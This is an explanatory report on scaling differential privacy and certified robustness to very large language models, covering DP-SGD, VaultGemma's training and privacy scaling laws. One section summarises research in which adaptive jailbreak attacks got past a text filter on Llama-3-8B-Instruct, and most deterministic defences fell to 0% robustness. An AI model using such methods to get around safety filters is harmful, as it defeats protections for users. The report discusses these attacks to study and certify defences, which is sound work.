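# Scaling differential privacy and certifiable defences to trillion-parameter language models

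## What do differential privacy and a robustness certificate promise?

Differential privacy and certified robustness are mathematical guarantees for machine-learning systems. Differential privacy (DP) limits what a trained model can reveal about any single piece of its training data. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change a model's output on a given input in a stated way. Researchers developed DP for database statistics and certificates mostly for image classifiers, which are much smaller problems than today's language models. There are new reasons to want both guarantees for large language models, because these models can reproduce passages of their training text, including private details, and attackers can get harmful answers from them by adding carefully chosen words to a request, which is called jailbreaking.

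### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts tokens well. For each training example, the computer calculates a gradient, which lists how fast the prediction error would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. Moving the parameters a small way against the gradient lowers the error. In practice, the training program averages the gradients over a batch of examples, updates the parameters once, and repeats this with new batches for many thousands of steps.

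A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × training tokens. About two of the six are for making a prediction and four are for computing the gradient. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the same rule for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

Most openly documented models with a trillion or more parameters are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so each token uses only some of the parameters. A current example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. For such a model the rule applies to the active parameters, which gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If every token used every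 parameter, training would take about 33 times as many operations.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Removing names from a dataset does not make it private. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, describe the best-known example. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. In an attack that cost her $20, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six people on the list shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his zip code, so she could identify his medical records.

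The agency had guarded against the attacks it could think of. DP avoids the need to guess, because it limits how far the published result can depend on any one record in the first place. Take a training procedure M that makes some random choices, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set V of possible results,

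Pr[M(D) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ V] + δ.

*Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025) gives this form, which must hold whether the extra record is in D or in D′. Here the "results" are trained models. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller numbers mean more privacy. Whoever trains the model must also choose the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. It can be a sequence of tokens, a document, or everything from one person.

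If ε = 2, the presence of one record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from δ. Suppose someone thinks the odds are even that a certain letter was in the training data. Even if they know every other document in the dataset and can study the model in any way, with unlimited computing power, those odds can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. A suspicion that started at 1% can rise to about 7%. So ε = 2 is a real but fairly loose limit. With ε = 0.1, even odds could become a probability of at most 52.5%.

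The δ term allows for rare failures, and it should be well below 1/N for a dataset of N records. A procedure that printed each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, yet it would expose δN records on average. McKenna and colleagues use δ = 10⁻⁸ by default.

Since the definition compares training with and without one record, it doesn't limit what the model would have learned without that record. If a thousand documents mention someone's illness, deleting one changes little, and the model may well repeat the fact. No finite ε makes identification impossible, either. The US standards agency NIST, which finalized guidelines for evaluating DP claims in 2025, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that identification is impossible.

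### Composition, post-processing and group privacy

Older privacy methods tend to fail when someone combines two published datasets. Fioretto and colleagues show this with k-anonymity, which blurs a table until every person in it looks the same as at least k − 1 others. In their constructed example, a state employer and a credit company each publish a table with k = 4, and one woman is in both. Only one combination of age range, partial zip code and credit score occurs in both tables, so it must be hers.

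DP also weakens when the same data goes through several computations, but at a known rate. The ε values add up, and so do the δ values, a property called composition. As *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) sets out, the sum holds even if each computation depends on the results of earlier ones, as in training, where every step starts from the parameters left by the previous one. Over many steps, though, simple addition gives a much looser bound than necessary. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) points to a tighter bound by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, the advanced composition theorem. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each and no δ, addition gives a total ε of 100, which is worthless as a guarantee. The theorem gives about 7, but with a δ of 10⁻⁸. Current software gets still tighter bounds by tracking the whole probability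 distribution of the privacy loss. Calculating the total for a training run in this way is called privacy accounting.

Anything computed from a differentially private result, without going back to the original data, keeps the same privacy guarantee. This property, called post-processing, would have stopped Sweeney, because combining the result with a voter list does not get an attacker past the bound. It also means a developer can publish the weights of a DP-trained model, compress it, train it further on public text or let it answer any number of questions without using more of the privacy budget.

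Group privacy concerns several records at once. Suppose two datasets differ by k records. One can walk from one dataset to the other by changing a single record at a time and apply the definition at each step. The factor e^ε then multiplies k times, and the δ terms pile up as δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), a geometric series. A procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one unit is therefore private for k units with

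ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Starting from ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives these values:

| Units k | ε_k | Largest change in odds, apart from δ_k | δ_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.00000001 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 0.00000008 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.76 |

If the privacy unit is one document and someone has ten documents in the training set, this formula gives no useful guarantee for the ten together. The row for k = 2 matters because some papers define DP by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. Steinke and Steinke point out that a replacement counts as two changes under their definition, so ε = 2 may be a different guarantee in different papers.

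### One step of private training

The standard algorithm for training a network with DP is DP-SGD, which modifies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch procedure described above. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ordinary SGD with two changes. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the batch's gradient before the update.

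A toy model with two parameters is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the batch has three documents and the clipping limit is 1.

| Document | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Recipe | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Forum post | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients sum to (1.2, −0.2). The program adds Gaussian noise to each entry, with a standard deviation equal to the noise multiplier σ times the clipping limit. With σ = 1, the draw might be (0.3, −0.5), which makes the noisy sum (1.5, −0.7). Dividing by the batch size of three gives (0.5, −0.23), and the program moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

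This protects the letter because no document can shift the clipped sum by more than 1, whatever its text, so noise of a fixed size can blur the difference. Removing the letter, for example, would change the sum from (1.2, −0.2) to (0.6, −1.0), a distance of exactly 1. If gradients weren't clipped, they could have any length, and no amount of noise chosen in advance would be certain to hide one document's effect.

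Both changes reduce accuracy. The unclipped gradients would have averaged (1.2, 0.67), so ordinary SGD would have lowered the second parameter. The private step raises it, and would have done so even without noise, because clipping removed most of the letter's influence. How much the noise hurts learning depends on the amount left on the averaged gradient, which McKenna and colleagues call the noise-batch ratio. In the toy example this ratio is 1/3, nearly as large as the bigger entry of the average clipped gradient. With 3,000 documents in the batch and the same σ, it would be 1/3,000. This is the main reason private training needs very large batches.

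Privacy accounting composes the many such steps in a training run into one ε and δ for the whole run. In the usual analysis, the program builds each batch by Poisson subsampling, which includes every example independently with a small fixed probability. The letter is then absent from most steps, and an observer cannot tell which, so the privacy loss from each step is smaller than if the letter were always there. The noisy gradient can go into any standard update rule, such as the Adam optimizer, because that is only post-processing. Since composition covers the output of every step, the guarantee would hold even against someone who had watched each noisy update, though a real attacker usually sees only the final model.

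### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate concerns a model that is already in use. Suppose a company runs a safety detector, a model that flags harmful requests, and it flags a certain request of 20 tokens. An attacker wants to reword the request so that it gets through. A proof first requires a threat model, the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as replacing up to two tokens with any others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this allows nearly two trillion versions of the request. A certificate is a proof that the detector flags all of them.

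Let s(x) be the detector's score for input x, and suppose the detector flags every input that scores at least τ. A certificate at x with radius r proves that s(x′) ≥ τ for every x′ within distance r of x. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem as finding the lowest score that any permitted change could produce and comparing it with τ. The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof succeeds. The model may withstand larger changes that the method is too crude to cover.

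Most defences for language models have no such proof and have only survived the attacks that somebody tried. Chen and colleagues show that this can be weak evidence of robustness. They put a filter that rejects unnatural-looking text in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and attacked it on 50 harmful requests. An attack tuned to the model alone succeeded 8% of the time, so a developer who ran only that test could have reported that the filter stops 92% of attacks. An attack tuned to the model and filter together succeeded 88% of the time with the same number of search steps, and 99.3% with a longer search. Across three models, the robustness of nearly all the deterministic defences they tested fell to 0%.

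A failed attack gives an upper bound on a model's worst-case robustness, since a better attack may exist, while a certificate gives a lower bound. The gap between them can be wide. The same strong attack, allowed to append 20 tokens, still failed more than 60% of the time against some defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the input. Chen and colleagues do not believe these defences are that robust. Twenty tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, so changing a detector's output should be easy. They think the randomness mostly hindered the search for a successful attack.

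A robustness certificate is also limited in scope. It applies to one input at a time and covers only the attacks in its threat model. For example, a proof that covers only token replacements gives no guarantee against insertions. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, even if the answer is wrong, so a detector that wrongly passes a harmful request could be certified to keep passing it under those attacks.

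### Why the two belong together

Differential privacy and robustness certificates both replace testing with proof, and both often rely on deliberately added noise. Each proves a limit on how far the output probabilities of a randomized computation can shift when a few of its many small inputs change. For differential privacy, the inputs are training records and the output is a model, while for a robustness certificate, they are the pixels of an image or the tokens of a prompt and the output is a prediction.

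Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, were the first to turn this observation into a defence, which they called PixelDP. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. A layer of noise inside the network makes its scores differentially private with respect to the pixels. Changing one pixel can then lower the expected score of the winning label by a factor of at most e^ε and raise a rival's by at most the same factor, again apart from δ. The label is safe if its expected score exceeds

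e^(2ε) × (the best rival's score) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Suppose ε = 0.5, δ is negligible, the winning score is 0.80 and the best rival score is 0.15. The threshold is 2.72 × 0.15 = 0.41, which is below 0.80, so no change to a single pixel can alter the label. For two pixels, group privacy doubles ε and the threshold becomes 7.39 × 0.15 = 1.11, so the certificate fails and the certified radius is one pixel.

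The method was practical because everything in the network after the noise layer counts as post-processing, so the proof doesn't depend on what those layers compute. Earlier certified defences had run only on small networks, while Lecuyer and colleagues could apply theirs to Inception, a large image classifier of the time. But the system has to run the network many times with fresh noise to estimate the expected scores, so the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Randomized smoothing, now the main way of certifying large models, grew out of the same idea.

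The two guarantees share mathematics, but neither can replace the other. PixelDP does not protect the privacy of the training images, and a model trained with DP-SGD can be as vulnerable to altered inputs as any other model.

Both guarantees are still far from the scale of the largest models. When McKenna and colleagues wrote in early 2025, the largest models trained with DP had hundreds of millions of parameters. Google's VaultGemma later reached one billion, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Certificates fall short mostly in their threat model. Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o against changes to about two tokens on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.

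## How good are the language models trained privately so far?

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, appears to be the largest language model pretrained entirely with DP. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text before it is fine-tuned on narrower data. VaultGemma has one billion parameters and performs roughly as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Yet training it took about as many operations as training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

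### From recurrent networks to VaultGemma

Some of the first private language models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) treated all of one user's data as the privacy unit and estimated that accuracy fell by only 0.13 percentage points at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. However, each training step needed data from about 5,000 users.

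Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, were harder to train privately. Anil, Kumar and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, in *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021). With ε = 5.36, it filled in 60.5% of the missing tokens correctly, against about 70% with ordinary training. The main improvement came from batches of about two million examples. With 32,768 examples per batch, the best of 30 trial runs reached only 38.5%. Relaxing the privacy budget helped much less. At a batch size of 65,536, increasing ε from 1.08 to 10.6 raised accuracy from 33% to 43%.

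Batches that large take a lot of computation. Over 20,000 steps, the private model processed about 42 billion examples, or 121 passes over the dataset. Ordinary training reaches 70% after 460 million examples. The private run processed 91 times as many and ended ten points lower.

Other groups have privately trained models of similar or smaller size. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a 2021 private BERT for medical text that was much less accurate than its non-private equivalent, and a 2022 private version of Google's T5 that was only slightly less accurate. In early 2025, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models of up to 778 million parameters to work out the scaling laws that Google then used to choose VaultGemma's settings.

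When Google released VaultGemma, it described the model as the largest and best-performing open model pretrained privately, and no larger one seems to have appeared by December 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters but names only one privately pretrained model, VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining.

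### What VaultGemma took to train

Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the following settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, the same as for Gemma 2 27B |
| Privacy unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Privacy budget | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
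| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips |

Each step processed about 530 million tokens, so the whole run processed 53 trillion, or about four passes over the data. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 6 × 1 billion × 53 trillion, or 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The same rule gives almost the same number of operations for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens.

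A developer who didn't need privacy would be unlikely to use that much compute on a model this small. McKenna and colleagues cite a standard recommendation of about 20 training tokens per parameter for non-private training. Under that rule, 3.2 × 10²³ operations would be enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Most of the operations went into making the batches large enough to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. With the clipping limit taken as 1, VaultGemma's noise-batch ratio was 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. This is the noise on each coordinate, so with a billion coordinates the whole noise vector has a length of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × √(10⁹) = 0.04. The average clipped gradient can't be longer than 1 and is usually much shorter, because the gradients of different sequences partly cancel. With the same noise multiplier but only 1,024 sequences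 per batch, the noise would have had a length of about 19 and swamped the gradient.

The need for large batches is also why Google trained VaultGemma on sequences of only 1,024 tokens. Shorter sequences take less computation, so Google could put more of them in each batch. As a result, the model can only take in about 1,024 tokens of text at a time.

### Is private training five years behind?

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B (its non-private model of the same size) and the largest version of GPT-2. The scores below are percentages, and the last column shows roughly what random guessing would score.

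| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likely next sentence) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | 33 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
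| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 25 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, no options given) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 0 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on every test, with by far the largest gap on TriviaQA. A model that always answered "yes" could match VaultGemma on BoolQ, where about 62% of the answers are "yes". VaultGemma's ARC-Challenge score is barely above chance.

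VaultGemma's results are mixed compared with GPT-2's. It scores nine points lower on HellaSwag and two and a half lower on PIQA, about the same on BoolQ and ARC-Easy, and five points higher on TriviaQA. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is higher than even Gemma 3's, which is hard to believe given the other scores, so I don't draw any conclusion from it.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing Google's VaultGemma, concluded that privately trained models are now about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. This is fair, if slightly generous, for scores at a similar model size, since GPT-2 was nearly six years old by then. But VaultGemma also benefited from years of progress in data and training methods, and it used far more computation than GPT-2.

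Training a model to GPT-2's level without privacy is now very cheap. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) lists a model with 561 million parameters that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a combined benchmark score, after about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It trained on 11.2 billion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. VaultGemma used more than 8,000 times as many, though Google tested it on a different set of benchmarks. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports a two-billion-parameter model that cost under $6,900 to train and comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model from 2024. That run used at most 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needed no more than about a nineteenth of VaultGemma's operations.

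OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020 with as many operations as VaultGemma took, and GPT-3 was far better than GPT-2. So at equal computation, private training in 2025 was more than five years behind non-private training.

### Why rare facts go missing

The large gap on TriviaQA suggests that private training is especially bad for factual knowledge. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each text into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

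| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| 231 on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| 250 older articles, chosen at random | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

The most surprising result is in the science row, where VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2. The science articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma's training data probably included them, while GPT-2's could not have.

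These models differ in more than privacy, so Ramesh and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including those on AI and science. On the AI topics, 37.7% of claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. GPT-J had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so the ε = 8 result gives no evidence that it learned the new facts. On science the drop was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5% at ε = 8.

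The automatic checker often disagreed with human annotators about which claims had support, but the annotators saw the same trend. Among the better articles, the annotators found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model with ε = 16. Both models made things up. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, the ordinary model described a tool for generating molecular structures, and the private model described a first-person shooter. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, which may be why the private models produce wrong details instead of leaving details out.

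Some of this loss follows directly from the definition of DP. Suppose a phone number occurs in one training sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would give the number in reply to some prompt with a probability of one in a million. The DP guarantee also covers the model's replies, because generating them is post-processing. With ε = 2, including the sequence can therefore raise the probability by a factor of at most e², to about 7.4 in a million. If three sequences contain the number, group privacy limits the probability to about 1 in 2,500, and if six do, the limit is 16%. The model could reliably reproduce the number without breaking the guarantee only if at least seven sequences contained it.

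Differential privacy limits how well a model can learn rare facts, whether they are harmless or private. If a village's population and a person's phone number are equally rare in the training data, a developer can't adjust ε so that the model learns the first but not the second.

The limits from group privacy show only what the guarantee permits, and in practice a model may need many more repetitions to learn a fact. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, repeating each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that occurred once per pass. With ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and with ε = 13 or less it learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 occurrences per pass even at ε = 1,311, which guarantees almost no privacy,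 and it learned none of the facts at stricter budgets.

These thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma. The experiment used batches of 64, so the noise-batch ratio at ε = 30 was about 0.008, more than 6,000 times VaultGemma's. A larger dataset allows larger batches and much less noise per example at the same ε, so the number of repetitions needed should fall.

Privately trained models also learn rare material less well than DP requires. An uncommon word may occur in millions of sequences, far too many for the guarantee to prevent a model from learning it. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) shows, in a simplified model, that private gradient descent has trouble learning low-frequency classes, while methods that estimate the curvature of the loss do not. Adam normally handles such imbalance better than plain SGD, but under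 DP the noise dominates its estimates of gradient size, so it behaves much like SGD. Better optimizers might therefore recover some of the missing accuracy on rare material without weakening the guarantee.

### Noise, clipping and model size

In pretraining, noise directly harms learning far more than clipping does. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT2-Large trained on computer code normally, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both, at ε = 8. Clipping alone made almost no difference to the speed of learning, while both versions with noise learned clearly more slowly.

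Their analysis explains why. With the best possible learning rate, the expected improvement in the loss per training example is approximately

½ |G|⁴ / [B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ² tr(H)/(B c²)].

Here G is the average gradient, B the batch size and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Σ measures how much gradients vary between examples, and c is the average factor by which clipping shrinks them. Ordinary training has the first two terms of the denominator, and DP adds the third. Clipping matters only through c, which shrinks the signal relative to the noise, so without noise it does no harm. A larger batch shrinks the third term but increases the first, so beyond some batch size, extra examples are mostly wasted.

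The formula assumes that clipping shortens the average gradient without changing its direction much. In the earlier three-document example, clipping did change the direction, because one document had a much longer gradient than the others. The experiment with GPT2-Large suggests this effect is small in real pretraining. Noise does less harm in fine-tuning, where Bu and colleagues consider clipping the main cause of the performance loss.

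Noise also becomes a bigger problem as models grow. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that when noise dominates, the useful part of each update shrinks in proportion to 1/√width, where width is the number of values in a layer. Doubling the width of every layer therefore removes about 30% of the signal unless the batch grows by about 41%. In the paper's tests on a small image classifier, settings tuned on narrow networks still worked on wide ones with clipping alone, but the standard rules for transferring them failed once noise was added.

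Private models are smaller mostly because the noise calls for larger batches, which leave fewer operations for training more parameters. McKenna and colleagues found that with 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The comparison with Gemma 3 1B doesn't include this effect because it holds model size fixed.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to VaultGemma's own loss. Gemma 3 1B was trained on a different mixture of data, and Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data, is about twice as large, so neither isolates the effect of private training. Measuring this directly would take two more training runs with VaultGemma's settings, one with clipping but no noise and one with neither, each using roughly as much compute as the original.

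## What would a private trillion-parameter model need in data and compute?

If the pattern in small models continues, a trillion-parameter model with ε between 1 and 10 would have to process 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ tokens in training, which takes 6 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁹ operations. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations. The pattern comes from McKenna and colleagues, whose largest model had 778 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates more than a thousandfold in model size. It also leaves open whether noise does more damage in a larger model, and theoretical results on this conflict.

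### Fitting a scaling law with privacy

A scaling law is a fitted function that predicts a model's loss (its average prediction error) from quantities such as the number of parameters and training tokens. Private training adds two more quantities, the privacy budget ε and the dataset size, and testing every combination would take far too many training runs. McKenna and colleagues assumed that both affect learning almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio. This let them train models at many noise-batch ratios and calculate afterwards which privacy budgets and dataset sizes correspond to each ratio.

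The models were BERTs with 4.5 to 778 million parameters, trained to fill in missing words (masked language modelling). Each trained for up to 128,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. The experiments used 18 noise levels, with noise-batch ratios from 2⁻⁶ down to 2⁻²³, plus a baseline without noise. The team recorded the loss every 100 steps and smoothed the results so that loss always fell with more steps and rose with more noise. To predict longer runs, they fitted the curve L = E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps and E is the loss that would remain after endless training. For everything else, they interpolated between the measured points.

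Suppose a developer has a compute budget of 10²² operations, data from 100 million people and a privacy limit of ε = 4. A program lists the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use the whole budget. For each combination, privacy accounting gives the smallest noise-batch ratio that keeps ε at 4, and the fitted function uses that ratio to predict the loss. The developer picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss before training any model.

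This only works if a batch of a million sequences behaves like a batch of 1,024 with the same noise-batch ratio. McKenna and colleagues checked this on their smallest model. At a ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the final loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 but 4.06 with batches of 8,192, although larger batches should do at least as well. They ruled out a badly chosen learning rate as the cause and saw the same effect in separate training code, but could not explain it. Most of the difference was between batches of 128 and 512, and the curves for 2,048 and 8,192 were very similar, so 1,024 is probably a reasonable stand-in for the much larger batches used in private training.

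Google changed the method in three ways before using it to plan VaultGemma. According to *VaultGemma*, the team trained each configuration at seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to find the best one, where the earlier work had tried three. They measured the effect of training length with five separate runs, because reading the loss partway through a long run makes short runs look worse than they are. They also used the fitted curves to fill in a dense grid of losses before interpolating. VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the method works, including for a model that predicts the next token instead of filling in gaps, but it comes from one run of a model only slightly larger than the biggest BERT.

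### When extra compute stops helping

Ordinary scaling laws usually assume unlimited text, so under them more compute always gives a better model. McKenna and colleagues found that private training with a fixed dataset and a fixed ε reaches a point where more compute barely improves the model. The table gives that point for several cases, assuming each person contributes one sequence.

| People in the dataset | ε | Useful compute (operations) | Best model size | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
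|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 2,300 | 5.89 |
| 1 million | 16 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 19,000 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 23,000 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 70 million | 67,000 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 49,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 16 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 150,000 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 130,000 | 1.36 |
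| 1 billion | 16 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 150,000 | 1.22 |

Ten times as much data lowers the loss nearly as much as raising ε from 1 to 16. Collecting more data is therefore the main way for a developer who wants a strong privacy guarantee to benefit from more compute.

The last three rows are less informative because they all have the same model size and similar losses, which may reflect the limited range of the experiments more than a real ceiling. In their conclusion, McKenna and colleagues suggest a billion-parameter model for a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and 10²³ operations. That is three times the model size in the table for almost the same resources.

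The ceiling follows from privacy accounting. If the batch size doubles, each example takes part in twice as many steps, so the noise on the summed gradient must increase to keep ε the same. While batches are a tiny part of the dataset, this increase is small and the noise-batch ratio nearly halves. Once batches are large enough, the noise grows almost as fast as the batch and the ratio barely changes. This happens at a batch size roughly proportional to N√(ε/T), where N is the number of people and T is the number of training steps. Doubling N doubles this batch size, while doubling ε raises it by only 41%.

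Limited data restricts model size even in training without privacy. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) models ordinary training on a fixed dataset with a term for overfitting, which grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of unique text. Because of this term, the best model has a finite size even with unlimited compute. The private ceiling in the table comes from noise alone, because the fitted function treats repeated sequences as new text. That assumption is generous, since the model in the row for 100 million people and ε = 1 goes through the dataset about 128 times.

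For ε between 1 and 10, the best private models usually train on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the standard 20 without privacy. For the same compute, the best private model is therefore much smaller than the best ordinary one. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against someone trying to find out whether a record was in the training data, the best ratio behaves more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio for ordinary training.

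### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

At 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ tokens. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives the totals at the start of this section. The next table compares these totals with real runs, assuming that the private model uses every parameter for every token, unlike a mixture of experts.

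| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 53 trillion | 53,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (not private) | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 33 trillion | 21 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Private model, low estimate | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Private model at VaultGemma's ratio | 1 trillion | 53,000 trillion | 53,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
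| Private model, high estimate | 1 trillion | 100,000 trillion | 100,000 | 6 × 10²⁹ |

Training the private model would take about 600 to 60,000 times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At VaultGemma's ratio, it would take as much compute as up to a million VaultGemma runs. Even one such run is too much for most researchers. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, wanted to compare private and ordinary models trained on the same data, but considered private pretraining at the necessary scale infeasible.

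If a developer used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for private training, the same ratios would give a model of about 4 to 40 billion parameters. The developer could still train a trillion parameters on fewer tokens, but the scaling law predicts that a smaller model would make better use of the compute.

The supply of text is also a problem. Even the low estimate would require 30 passes over a dataset as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and the high estimate would require 3,000. Nobody has shown that a model privately pretrained on ordinary text keeps improving over so many passes.

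These estimates extrapolate the law by about three orders of magnitude in model size. They also apply ratios from masked language modelling to next-token prediction, although VaultGemma's ratio falls within the same range. Many combinations of settings come within 1% of the best loss, so the ratios are rough even where McKenna and colleagues measured them. If anything, the low estimate looks optimistic, because they found that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the compute budget.

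### How long does the noise vector get?

One reason larger models might need more data is that, at a fixed noise-batch ratio, the length of the noise vector grows as √d, where d is the number of parameters. VaultGemma's noise vector had a length of about 0.04, so a trillion-parameter model with the same settings would have one of about 1.2. That is longer than the averaged clipped gradient, whose length is at most 1.

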